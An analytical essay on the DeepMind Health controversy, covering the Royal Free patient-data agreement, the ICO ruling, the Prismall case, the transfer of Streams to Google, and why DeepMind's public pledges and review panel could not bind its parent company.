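# What the DeepMind Health controversy means for trust in AI lab commitments

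## The Royal Free agreement and the move to Google

DeepMind Health was the healthcare unit of DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. Since 2015, both companies have belonged to Alphabet, Google's holding company. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that warned hospital clinicians when a patient showed signs of acute kidney injury. To build and test the app, DeepMind obtained the records of about 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public hospital trust. The UK data protection regulator later ruled that the trust had broken the law when it supplied them. DeepMind had said publicly that the records would never be connected to Google, and in November 2018 it announced that the Streams team would move into Google. Commentators have since used the episode to ask how far anyone can rely on promises from an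 AI company that another company owns.

### Streams and the 2015 agreement

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt drop in kidney function. Clinicians can diagnose it from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product, but hospitals often notice it late. Royal Free London (2016) cited an estimate of nearly 40,000 extra deaths a year in England associated with the condition. In 2014 NHS England recommended that hospitals adopt a standard algorithm that detects it from creatinine results. Streams ran that algorithm on incoming blood tests and within seconds sent an alert to a specialist's phone, with the patient history relevant to treatment. The app used no AI. TechCrunch called it a curious departure for an AI specialist and noted that DeepMind had hired an outside studio to design it.

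The project began in July 2015, when clinicians at Royal Free approached DeepMind. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) gives a detailed account of the deal. Both writers are critics of it. Julia Powles is a legal scholar, and Hal Hodson is the journalist who first reported the deal's scale. At the end of September 2015 the trust signed an eight-page information sharing agreement with Google UK Limited rather than DeepMind. The agreement covered many patients without kidney disease. DeepMind would receive identifiable records of every admission, discharge and transfer since 2010, and the result of every blood test from the previous five years. It would also receive records from critical care and from accident and emergency, including diagnoses and procedures that ranged from kidney transplants to setting broken bones.

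The permitted uses were broad as well. Besides kidney alerts, DeepMind could build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and a platform called Patient Rescue that would supply analytics to NHS trusts. No clause ruled out using AI on the data or addressed how DeepMind would keep the data separate from other data Google held. In January 2016 the two sides also signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding that listed further projects, including predicting deaths and readmissions and managing beds.

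The transfer of records began on 18 November 2015. Nobody had asked or told the patients. The trust then tested a prototype, with technical support from DeepMind, for three days that December, a week in February 2016 and three days in May. DeepMind announced the project on 24 February 2016 without saying how many records it held. The public learned the number on 29 April, when *New Scientist* published details from a copy of the agreement. Hodson reported there that the data would include information about people with HIV, and details of drug overdoses and abortions.

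According to ITPro's *Google's DeepMind can read 1.6 million NHS patients' records*, Google said that Streams needed every patient's data because the hospitals kept no separate set for kidney patients. Stephen Powis, the trust's medical director, gave a fuller defence in July, in Royal Free London's *Request for information* (2016). He wrote that a clinician who receives an alert wants to see older blood tests, earlier kidney injuries and any past transplant, and that a patient could come to avoidable harm if that history were missing. Powles and Hodson objected that, by the trust's own figure, kidney injury affects about one in six inpatients, so as many as five sixths of patients might have no need of Streams, though they conceded that this fraction was very uncertain. They added that the same reasoning would entitle DeepMind to hold every NHS patient's records in case one of them someday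 needed Streams.

### Controller and processor

Legal responsibility for this depended on who was the data controller and who was the data processor under the Data Protection Act 1998, then in force. A controller decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how personal data is used. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, under a written contract and only on the controller's instructions. For instance, a hospital that pays a software firm to store its records remains the controller, and the firm is a processor. The controller had the main duties under the Act and was liable for damages if it breached them.

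Royal Free and DeepMind maintained throughout that the trust was the controller and DeepMind its processor. Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on patient confidentiality as National Data Guardian, doubted that their contract fitted this description. In June 2016 she asked the trust why it appeared to have used the kind of contract that two controllers sign (Caldicott, *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian's Panel*, 2016). Powis replied that the agreement was between a controller and a processor. Caldicott was still unconvinced in October, when she told the regulator that parts of the document resembled a sharing agreement between controllers and that it therefore lacked some of the necessary controls (National Data Guardian, *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind*, 2016).

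Powles and Hodson went further and argued that DeepMind was probably a joint controller. The company stored, structured and formatted the records using expertise that the hospital did not have, and in their view a label in a contract could not change that. They borrowed an example from the regulator's guidance, in which a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company counts as more than a processor because it uses its own secret knowledge to choose what data to collect and how to analyse it.

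### The new contracts and the National Data Guardian

On 10 November 2016 Royal Free ended its agreement with Google UK Limited and signed two contracts with DeepMind itself, one for services and one for processing information. Royal Free London's *Request for Information* (2016), a letter to Caldicott, lists all the documents with their dates. The new partnership was to last five years. Royal Free and DeepMind published the contracts with some redactions and planned to extend Streams to sepsis and organ failure. The trust and the outside reviewers DeepMind had appointed that year could review a log of every access to the data. But the number of patients stayed the same, and the kinds of data were broadly unchanged. Clinicians at Royal Free began using the app in early 2017.

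None of this settled whether the original transfer was lawful. Royal Free had relied on implied consent, which assumes that patients agree when the people treating them share their records for "direct care". Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, rejected this argument in December 2016 in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016). She wrote that developing a new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will deliver it, and that implied consent covers only what patients would reasonably expect. She repeated the point in a February 2017 letter, which Sky News obtained and published in May. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017) reported the letter, and the phrase "inappropriate legal basis" became attached to the affair.

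In reply, Royal Free London argued that NHS hospitals routinely check new systems against real patient data and that no responsible hospital would skip this step. Caldicott had accepted that such testing mattered, but she objected to the trust's legal basis for sharing the records. She had no statutory powers at the time and left the decision to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

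### The ICO ruling of July 2017

On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled that Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The Act contained eight principles, and Denham found breaches of four. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017), summarised them from her letter to the trust:

- Principle 1 requires fair and lawful processing. The trust had not been open enough with patients, and it had met none of the legal conditions for using their data in this way.
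- Principle 3 forbids the use of excessive data. Testing an app did not justify the transfer of 1.6 million records.
- Principle 6 protects people's rights over their data. The trust had told patients too little about the processing, and people who do not know about a use of their data cannot object to it.
- Principle 7 covers security and contracts with processors. The 2015 agreement did too little to hold DeepMind to the minimum of data and to limited purposes.

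In the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, Denham also criticised the trust for assessing the project's effect on privacy only after DeepMind already had the data.

The ICO could fine a data controller up to £500,000. Denham instead asked Royal Free to sign an undertaking, a formal commitment to the regulator. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists four requirements: the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an outside audit. Streams could keep running in the meantime. The announcement didn't explain why the ICO stopped short of a fine, and lawyers read the decision differently. Mishcon de Reya thought one might have expected a penalty close to the maximum. But a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or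 distress, and A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) found it hard to see how this one could have met that test.

DeepMind signed nothing, because Denham accepted that it was a processor. Her letter to the trust named Royal Free as the controller, and the duties she found had been breached were the controller's. The A&O Shearman lawyers called DeepMind's involvement largely a red herring, since most of the same failings would have arisen if the hospital had built and tested the app alone. The outcome might have been different under the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018 and placed more duties on processors. IAPP (2017), the newsletter of a privacy professionals' association, suggested that DeepMind could have shared the liability under it.

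DeepMind nevertheless admitted fault on the day of the ruling. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, and Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon on its health team, wrote in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017) that they had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data, and had thought too little about how people would feel about a large technology company working in health. They had treated Streams as a tool for clinicians and neglected their accountability to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. They also said that they should have publicised the work in 2015 and that the first agreement should have been more detailed. They pointed out, however, that the ICO had recognised DeepMind as a processor acting on the trust's instructions.

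The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit, which Royal Free published in 2018. It recommended that DeepMind have an express duty to tell the trust if it thought an instruction unlawful, and that the trust terminate the 2016 memorandum, according to DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*. Some years later a patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal has since upheld that decision. Mourby (2025) explains in *Private by default* that a group claim of this kind had to rest on what all its members had in common. The judge therefore had to imagine the patient with the weakest case, perhaps someone who left before seeing a clinician and had posted about the visit online.

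### The transfer, 2018 to 2021

DeepMind announced on 13 November 2018 that the team behind Streams would join Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) gave reasons that were mostly about scale. Google knew how to build products for a billion users, and it had just hired David Feinberg, an American health executive, to lead its health work. They wanted Streams to become an "AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere", while DeepMind would concentrate on research. The team would stay in London under King. The three wrote that patient data would remain under the hospitals' strict control.

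Nine days after the announcement, King said that no contracts had passed to Google "at this stage" and that none would without the hospitals' consent. A Royal Free spokesperson gave the same assurance in Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018): "nothing will change without our consent". The handover then took ten months, partly because the trusts were deciding what to do. When it was completed on 18 September 2019, DeepMind (2019) said its partners had had time to ask questions and "to choose whether to continue".

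Each hospital trust did have to agree, and one of the six declined. Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) gives the outcome for each:

| Trust | Work with DeepMind | Decision in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Free | Streams | Moved to Google |
| Imperial College Healthcare | Streams | Moved to Google |
| Taunton and Somerset | Streams, in a 2018 pilot | Moved to Google, though it had stopped using the app |
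| Yeovil District Hospital | Streams, under evaluation | Declined |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital | Research on eye scans | Moved to Google |
| University College London Hospitals | Research on radiotherapy planning | Moved to Google |

Yeovil's stated reason was that it did not need the app. It raised no objection about privacy and said it would keep talking to Google Health about other technology. Taunton and Somerset had two years left on its contract and "novated" it, meaning that Google replaced DeepMind as the other party. Royal Free signed new agreements with Google Health UK to replace its existing ones and planned to move Streams onto Google's cloud servers. Royal Free remained the data controller. Unlike the 2016 contracts, the new ones were not published. David Maguire, an analyst at the King's Fund, told *New Scientist* that this "creates an unnecessary uncertainty" (quoted in Farquhar,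 2019).

In August 2021, as Google was breaking up its health division, it confirmed that it would shut Streams down, a decision it said it had made before the reorganisation. According to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*, nearly all the NHS trusts had already stopped using the app. Royal Free was still using it and expected to continue for the near future, though its five-year partnership from 2016 was nearly over. Google chose to focus on Care Studio, a tool for searching health records that it was piloting in American hospitals.

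## Did the move break DeepMind's promise?

DeepMind gave its promise about Google several times before the move, and the wording varied:

- In July 2016, after criticism of the Royal Free deal, Mustafa Suleyman wrote that "DeepMind operates autonomously from Google". He added that at no stage would patient data "ever be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Hern (2018), in *Google 'betrays patient trust' with DeepMind Health move*, gives the date.
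- In March 2017 DeepMind said it had publicly assured people that the Royal Free records would never be joined with Google user data, according to The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind made ‘inexcusable’ errors handling UK health data, says report*.
- In July 2017, in DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), a reply to its outside reviewers, the company noted that it had "committed never to link patient data to Google products or services".
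- In June 2018 the website's list of frequently asked questions read: "data will never be connected to Google accounts or services". The reviewers quoted this line in their second annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018)).

All four versions are about data, and none mentions who would own Streams or employ the people who ran it. The March 2017 version is the narrowest, since it rules out only merging hospital records with Google's data on its own users. The versions that mention Google's products or services cover more, but DeepMind never explained how much more. Some press accounts stated the promise more broadly than any of the four versions. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears*, for example, described a repeated promise never to share data with the parent company.

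Suleyman's remark about autonomy described how DeepMind worked in 2016 and did not commit anyone to keeping it that way. But it was in the same sentence as the promise, and readers could reasonably have taken it as a reason to believe the promise. The remark was also open to doubt at the time. The 2015 agreement with Royal Free described DeepMind as "a group within Google UK Ltd", a passage the High Court judge quoted in a later patients' claim (Williams (2023), in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor*). Responding to the first criticism of the deal, Suleyman told the *Guardian* that DeepMind could draw on Google's secure infrastructure because "we're such a core part of Google" (reported in IBTimes UK, *Google DeepMind co-founder attempts to soothe privacy concerns amid NHS data-sharing controversy*).

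### Use and custody

The pledge could mean that nobody would combine patients' records with Google accounts or use them for Google's own purposes, such as advertising. In that case, it would matter little which company ran Streams. The pledge could also mean that the records would stay with an organisation separate from Google.

The move changed who had custody of the records. According to evidence that Google gave the High Court, DeepMind originally kept them on servers in locked cages that it rented in another company's British data centre. Only a few DeepMind staff could access the servers, and the records were kept apart from other data that DeepMind and Google processed. After the handover, Google itself was the data processor for the trusts that had agreed to the move. If DeepMind's pledge covered custody, the move broke it, but whether the pledge went that far is disputed.

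### The critics' case

Julia Powles thought the move clearly broke the promise. "The whole Streams app is now a Google product," she said in The Verge's *Privacy advocates sound the alarm after Google grabs DeepMind UK health app*, calling the move "an atrocious breach of trust". She dismissed the distinction between sharing data with Google and becoming part of Google as "a sleight of hand". Her summary of the pledge, that DeepMind would never connect Streams with Google, is looser than anything in the list above, but the 2016 wording supports her well enough. Suleyman had ruled out any association between patient data and Google products, and Streams, which held patient data, became a Google product. The move fits that wording only if "products" meant Google's other products, such as Gmail or its advertising business. That may well be what DeepMind meant, but patients had no way to know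 it.

Powles also told the *Financial Times*, in an article that the trade association BIIA reprinted, that the promise was "meaningless without a contractual back-up and now we have proof". In their 2017 paper, she and Hal Hodson had similarly objected that the 2015 agreement had no terms to keep the records apart from Google's other data. They worried that outsiders would be unable to tell whether Google was looking at the records, though they did not allege that it was. They compared the public's position to standing in front of a one-way mirror.

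DeepMind had replied in 2017 that its public assurances, together with the Data Protection Act, made such a clause unnecessary. That reply looks weak in hindsight because it offered the assurances as a substitute for a contract term. Powles's "proof" needs some qualification, though, because by 2018 DeepMind had newer contracts that did limit how it could use the records. But patients had no contractual power to preserve the separation from Google. The hospitals could agree to end it, and five of the six did.

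The campaign group medConfidential, which had complained about the deal to the regulator in 2016, lists the move in its chronology as "breaking previous promises". One of its researchers, Sam Smith, was more careful when he spoke to The Verge, and pointed to a gap in the promise. He said DeepMind and Suleyman had been adamant that they wouldn't give data to Google, but this "didn't cover Alphabet giving all of DeepMind Health to Google".

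medConfidential had a wider complaint as well, which was that DeepMind's assurances in general were unreliable. It describes the 2015 deal as one that allowed DeepMind to feed patients' records to an AI, and says that what the company told a research ethics committee turned out to be untrue. DeepMind did apply to an NHS committee in October 2015 to study whether machine learning could predict kidney injury better than the standard algorithm, and the committee approved the study that November. Google's position in court was that this belonged to a broader project it never pursued, and that it processed the records only for Streams. Williams noted that the patients' side could not specifically contradict this, though their barrister pointed out that Google had given little detail about when or why it dropped the broader project.

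The account DeepMind gave in November 2018 also changed afterwards. The Verge reported at the time that only the team working on commercial applications would move, and that research such as the work on eye disease would stay under DeepMind's control. By September 2019, the two trusts with research contracts had moved those contracts to Google too.

### DeepMind's defence

DeepMind replied that it had kept the part of the promise that protected patients. A spokesperson said the hospitals still made all decisions about how their data was used, and that the contracts, audits and data protection law applied as before. Earlier in 2018, the company had told its reviewers that it was "legally and contractually bound" to use patient information only to improve care and only on the hospitals' instructions, and that any other use would be against the law.

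The reviewers had largely confirmed this. They found clear restrictions on the use of data in every contract they read, and no sign that DeepMind wanted to sell the data or use it to tune advertising. A lawyer they commissioned had also concluded that DeepMind was a data processor. These protections did not depend on DeepMind's good intentions. If Google took over as processor and used kidney patients' blood tests to target advertisements, it would be going beyond the hospitals' instructions, just as DeepMind would have been. DeepMind and Royal Free had also argued in 2017 that the arrangement was not unusual. In a joint statement quoted in ITPro's *NHS and DeepMind data deal was "inexcusable", say academics*, they said that every trust in the country uses IT systems to give clinicians access to patients' histories under the same rules.

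Julian Huppert's support is harder to dismiss than the company's own statements, because he had chaired the review panel until that summer and his last report had pressed DeepMind hard about its links to Google. On the day of the announcement, he still told the *Financial Times* that he was confident Google would handle the data judiciously. Records would remain "under the strict control of the NHS hospitals", he said, "and that won't change".

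Later events partly support him. Yeovil was able to refuse the transfer. In November 2019, two months after Google took over, Royal Free ordered the deletion of much of the patient data in Streams, leaving only records from January 2018 onwards. This comes from Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped develop Streams and later gave evidence for Google, so it is the company's account. But it describes a hospital giving instructions and a data processor following them, which is how the arrangement was supposed to work.

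Nobody has shown that Google misused the records after the transfer, whether by linking them to its users' accounts or by using them for advertising. Before the move, the reviewers looked for sharing with Google and found none "as far as we can ascertain", according to their first report, quoted in Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017). After the move, the panel was gone and the new contracts were unpublished, so the lack of evidence of misuse is less reassuring than it would be if someone independent had kept checking.

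If the pledge was about use, then, DeepMind seems to have kept it. The problem for DeepMind is that the contracts already restricted use of the records to what the hospitals instructed. A public "never" could add a limit that would apply even if a hospital agreed to something else. If the pledge was about custody, it set such a limit, but that limit did not hold once the hospitals agreed to the move.

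### The mammography project

Five months before the announcement, the review panel had found a case in which nobody could tell whether DeepMind was keeping its word. In November 2017, DeepMind Health had joined a research project with the Cancer Research UK Imperial Centre to see whether machine learning could find breast cancer in mammograms. The project began with scans from about 7,500 women, taken from a de-identified research database that had been open to research groups around the world for years. The plan was to use a Google cloud service.

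The panel compared this with the statement on DeepMind's website. If people took "never be connected to Google accounts or services" to mean that DeepMind would use only other companies' clouds, the panel wrote, the project "might lead some to think that this promise was already being broken". The panel did not take that view. It noted that many large companies choose Google's cloud because it is secure, and it asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "never be connected" meant.

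People could honestly disagree about whether DeepMind kept its promise, because the wording is unclear. Google's cloud is a Google service in any ordinary sense, and data stored on it is connected to it, so on a literal reading DeepMind broke the promise. But if "connected" means combined with information about Google's users, storage doesn't count, and DeepMind kept it. The word "data" is just as unclear. Suleyman had spoken of patient data, and one could argue that scans without names attached are no longer that, whereas the website's promise referred only to "data". Google's own AI health team was also a partner in the project, which looks like a closer connection than rented storage, though the panel did not raise it in this context.

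DeepMind did not settle it either. The panel had also recommended that DeepMind specify what data could ever go to other parts of Alphabet. King's reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (2018), said that hospitals remained in full control and that DeepMind would explore ways to make the binding legal frameworks clearer, but it did not define "connected". When Royal Free later planned to move Streams to Google's cloud, the same ambiguity applied to records with patients' names.

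### What the law could enforce

The hospitals had the most direct remedies. They could refuse to transfer their contracts, and according to Smith they could also use break clauses to leave, though this would cause the NHS and DeepMind some embarrassment. Patients were not parties to those contracts. They tried to hold the companies to account in court in *Prismall v Google*, but their claim did not rest on the pledge.

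Andrew Prismall had received extensive treatment at Royal Free. He first brought a claim under data protection law in September 2021, and dropped it four months later after the Supreme Court's decision in *Lloyd v Google*, another mass claim over personal data. The claim for misuse of private information followed in April 2022, against both Google UK and DeepMind. He alleged that the companies had wrongfully:

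- obtained the records under a contract that let them do more than care for patients or build Streams;
- stored the records before Streams was ready;
- used them in the app's research and development;
- used them to develop or prove their general capabilities, with a view to future business.

He sought damages only for patients' loss of control over their information. He did not complain about the use of records to treat patients once Streams went live in February 2017, and none of the four allegations concerned the move to Google.

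A person bringing such a claim must show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, which the court then weighs against any justification the defendant has. Claims over trivial matters fail. The rules also require everyone in a representative claim to have the "same interest", so this claim had to succeed even for the patient with the weakest case. The patient Williams imagined had gone to hospital only once, about nothing sensitive, and had made the visit public. The record held little more than a name and part of an address, and nobody had looked at it while DeepMind stored it.

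Williams assumed in Prismall's favour that the companies had wider commercial plans when they received the data, and that they had stored it for up to a year in ways that went beyond direct care. She still found that this patient had no realistic prospect of success and could expect no more than nominal damages. Prismall could not rely on patients with more sensitive records, because then the members of the group would no longer have the same interest. She struck out the claim in May 2023 and refused to let him try again with a smaller group.

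Three appeal judges dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024 (Court of Appeal, *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another*, 2024). *Misuse of private information* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024) reports that they accepted that patients would normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in any medical notes that identify them. But a claim for misuse of private information must meet a threshold of seriousness, and a claim by a patient who had posted the same information on social media might not meet it. The court said a group claim of this kind was "always going to be very difficult to bring".

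Neither court ruled on whether the move to Google broke DeepMind's pledge, and Prismall could have won without such a ruling. Williams also said she was not deciding whether some patients might win if they sued individually. There was no trial, and she mostly did not try to resolve disputes of fact, including one about the testing of Streams. Google said that clinicians had looked at the records of only 200 to 300 patients in that testing, and that the ICO had misunderstood this when it ruled against Royal Free. Prismall's barrister replied that the court should not assume the regulator was wrong.

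## Why DeepMind could not bind its parent company

Patients had no contract that let them enforce DeepMind's pledge, and the hospitals were free to agree to the move. The pledge therefore needed protection inside the companies to survive a change of plan at Google. A company that owns all of another's shares can replace its directors, and the new directors can drop any policy the old ones announced. They can't simply drop a contract with an outsider, such as a hospital. To make a promise last, DeepMind had to put it in a contract or persuade its owner to give up some power.

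DeepMind had three bodies that were supposed to keep its work ethical. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014. The Independent Review Panel followed in 2016, and DeepMind Ethics and Society, a research unit, in 2017. They differed a good deal in what they could do:

| | 2014 ethics board | Independent Review Panel | DeepMind Ethics and Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it? | Not public, though DeepMind's founders reportedly controlled it | Mustafa Suleyman | DeepMind |
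| What could it see? | Not public | DeepMind Health's work, including unredacted contracts | No announced right to inspect products |
| What could it stop? | Reportedly, the use of a future human-level AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who could close it? | Not public | DeepMind, and later Google | DeepMind |

### The 2014 ethics board

Google beat Facebook to buy DeepMind, and the terms of the sale included an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. For years afterwards, DeepMind said the board existed but declined to say who sat on it or what it discussed, according to VentureBeat's *Alphabet's DeepMind sets up ethics and society unit*. The board first met in early 2016, two years after the sale, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017).

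A 2019 article in *1843*, *The Economist*'s magazine, gave the first details of the ethics board's powers. According to 9to5Google's summary, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, which barred Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. The summary said the agreement also gave the board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created, meaning a system that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Futurism, drawing on the same article, reported that Demis Hassabis and his original team, rather than Google, controlled the board. The account of the contract came from an unnamed person familiar with the deal.

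If that account is right, this was the strongest of the three arrangements, because Google had signed it. But it did nothing for Royal Free's patients. Streams used no AI, and Suleyman said in 2017 that the board concentrated on the ethics of AGI, which Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* described as 10 to 30 years away. The timing of the sale helps explain why the arrangement didn't protect patients. DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power in 2014, when two large companies wanted to buy the company, but it held no hospital records until after Google bought it.

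### DeepMind Ethics and Society

DeepMind launched its ethics research unit on 3 October 2017, three months after the data protection regulator ruled against Royal Free. Its leaders were Verity Harding, who had run public policy for Google's European business, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant. They started with eight full-time staff and planned to have about 25 within a year. Six outside fellows advised the unit, including the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the climate campaigner Christiana Figueres and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

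DeepMind Ethics & Society did research and had no power over DeepMind's products. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) gave the unit two aims: helping the people who build AI to apply ethics in their work, and helping the public to foresee and shape its effects. Its subjects included algorithmic bias, privacy, the economic effects of AI and autonomous weapons. DeepMind promised to publish all the research, and the unit's principles called for openness about its funding. None of this involved reviewing Streams or deciding what DeepMind could do with patient data. Quartz saw "no indication" that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work.

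Some coverage was hopeful. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) suggested that the unit might help DeepMind avoid another misuse of data like the one in the NHS. Other outlets were suspicious, partly because of the Royal Free affair. The headline of The Register's *DeepMind now has an ethics unit* added that one "may have helped when it ate 1.6m NHS patient details". According to Silicon Republic, TechCrunch was troubled by the secrecy around the older ethics board and by the idea of a company paying for research into its own ethics.

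The unit had been in development for 18 months, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017), so work on it began around April 2016. That was long before the ruling, so it would be unfair to treat the unit as a hurried response to it, though *New Scientist* revealed that same month how many records DeepMind had. The public record contains little about what became of the unit later.

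### What the Independent Review Panel could do

The panel came much closer to being a check on the health work. DeepMind announced it in February 2016, together with DeepMind Health. Suleyman wrote that he wanted critics who would "yell at us", and he chose nine people who had not worked with him before. They elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair.

He also gave members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel a lot of freedom. They signed no secrecy agreements, although Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing. Members could speak to the press whenever they liked and set their own agenda, and their only obligation was to publish a report each year. They also had a budget of £50,000 to hire any outside expert without asking DeepMind. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and DeepMind agreed to increase the budget.

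The reviewers spent the money well. They had a security firm visit DeepMind's data centre and test the app and servers. The firm found 11 weaknesses, one of medium severity and the rest low. The lawyer who judged DeepMind to be a data processor also thought the company had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data. Ergonomics specialists pointed out that clinicians could not use the app's screen while wearing surgical gloves.

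The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel published all this, along with its own criticism. In 2017 it complained that DeepMind had made little effort to engage the public about its links to Google. A year later it found that DeepMind's work with patients had improved greatly, with a new user group and a series of public events. DeepMind had also dealt with the security findings. But the panel wrote that an explanation of the relationship with Google was still "conspicuous by its absence". DeepMind evidently responded to criticism, at least on matters it was able and willing to change.

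The panel had no power beyond that. It could not block a contract or a transfer of data, and DeepMind did not have to follow its recommendations. It could look into DeepMind Health, but any decision to take over the unit would come from above it. DeepMind also controlled who joined the panel and whether it continued. Under rules agreed by 2018, the chair and a DeepMind Health representative nominated new reviewers, and Suleyman, as DeepMind's head of applied AI, made the final decision. Reviewers would receive £6,157 a year, which they had requested because the workload had become too heavy for volunteers. They had to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, a much weaker restriction than a veto.

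### The panel's 2018 question and its closure

In June 2018 the reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change if the current managers left. They accepted that the law would still apply to whoever was in charge, but they asked "could this all be ended?" about the steps DeepMind Health had taken beyond what the law required.

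The panel had already seen in the mammography project how hard it was to tell what the pledge about Google covered. Clearer wording would not have solved this second problem, because an owner can overrule even a clear promise. The panel encouraged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet and from the rest of DeepMind. It also formally recommended that the company look for ways to make public commitments reliable, even those that were not legally binding, in case the leadership changed or the owners decided otherwise, but the report did not propose a mechanism. DeepMind Health might have written the commitments into its contracts with hospitals, but then they would have been legally binding, and a hospital could still have agreed to change them. Alphabet could also have accepted limits on its own power as owner, but DeepMind Health had no means of imposing them.

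Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and said that the panel had been designed for a British unit and was unlikely to suit a global one. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2019 that Google was disbanding the panel. According to the newspaper's sources, reviewers and the company had privately disagreed over access to information, whether the panel's recommendations should be binding, and how much independence DeepMind could keep from Google.

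The *Journal*'s account seems to conflict with the panel's annual reports, which praised DeepMind for its openness. They may both be accurate, since the panel could have had access to contracts and servers but not to plans for the unit's future. Google's reason for closing the panel was also somewhat plausible, because the reviewers were British experts whose work was mostly about NHS hospitals. But every hospital that moved its Streams contract to Google in 2019 was an NHS hospital, so Google could have kept the panel for them while it set up something else for other countries.

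The panel's closure largely answered the question it had raised. The panel was a voluntary commitment, and it ended when the health team moved to Google. The practice of publishing contracts, which the reviewers had urged DeepMind to adopt as firm policy, ended too. But the hospitals could refuse the transfer because their contracts gave them that right, and Yeovil did refuse. DeepMind's leadership also changed in December 2019, when Suleyman, who had made the promise and appointed the panel, left for a job at Google.

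That same spring, on 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met. This dispute was about the council's membership, whereas the health panel's was reportedly about powers and access. But Google had appointed the council's members and could dissolve it at any time, so the council would have been no better placed than the panel to resist Google's decisions.

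### Project Mario

DeepMind's leaders had been trying to loosen Google's control well before the panel asked about it. From 2015 they negotiated with Google over making DeepMind semi-independent, under the code name Project Mario. According to the fullest account, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), DeepMind proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

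If such a board decided by simple majority, Alphabet would need two votes from outside its own group to win a vote, and DeepMind could defeat it with the support of two independents. None of the three existing bodies gave anyone that kind of power over the health unit. Whether the new board would have had a say in moving a product team would have depended on its terms. But it could have entrenched DeepMind's separation, because Alphabet itself would have accepted a limit on its power.

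Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected. In early 2017 he proposed instead to fold DeepMind's applied team, including the health unit, into Google. DeepMind announced in November 2018 that the Streams team would move to Google.

When Suleyman wrote in July 2016 that DeepMind operated autonomously from Google, its leaders were negotiating for more autonomy than they had. DeepMind repeated its assurances about the data in March 2017, at about the time of Pichai's proposal, and again that July. By June 2018, when the reviewers asked whether Alphabet could override DeepMind Health's promises, Pichai had already suggested taking over the whole unit.

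The assurances could still have been sincere. They were about data, and DeepMind could have meant to keep the data separate wherever the team ended up. DeepMind's leaders may also have expected to defeat Pichai's proposal. But by then they had good reason to doubt that DeepMind would keep running the health unit, and the public statements did not mention this. The panel's published reports don't mention Project Mario either. It is not publicly known whether DeepMind told the reviewers about it in private.

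Google had commercial reasons, unrelated to patients' records, to refuse DeepMind's plan. It had bought the company and was supplying the money and computing power for its research, and a board that Alphabet could not control might have kept the results out of Google's products. The health unit was further weakened because it had not settled how it would make money. In 2018 the reviewers wondered whether it might never turn a profit in Britain and was really meant to gain experience for other markets, or to promote Google services such as cloud storage. Google already had the engineers and customers to take a product abroad, so it would probably have wanted the health team whatever DeepMind had said about its independence.

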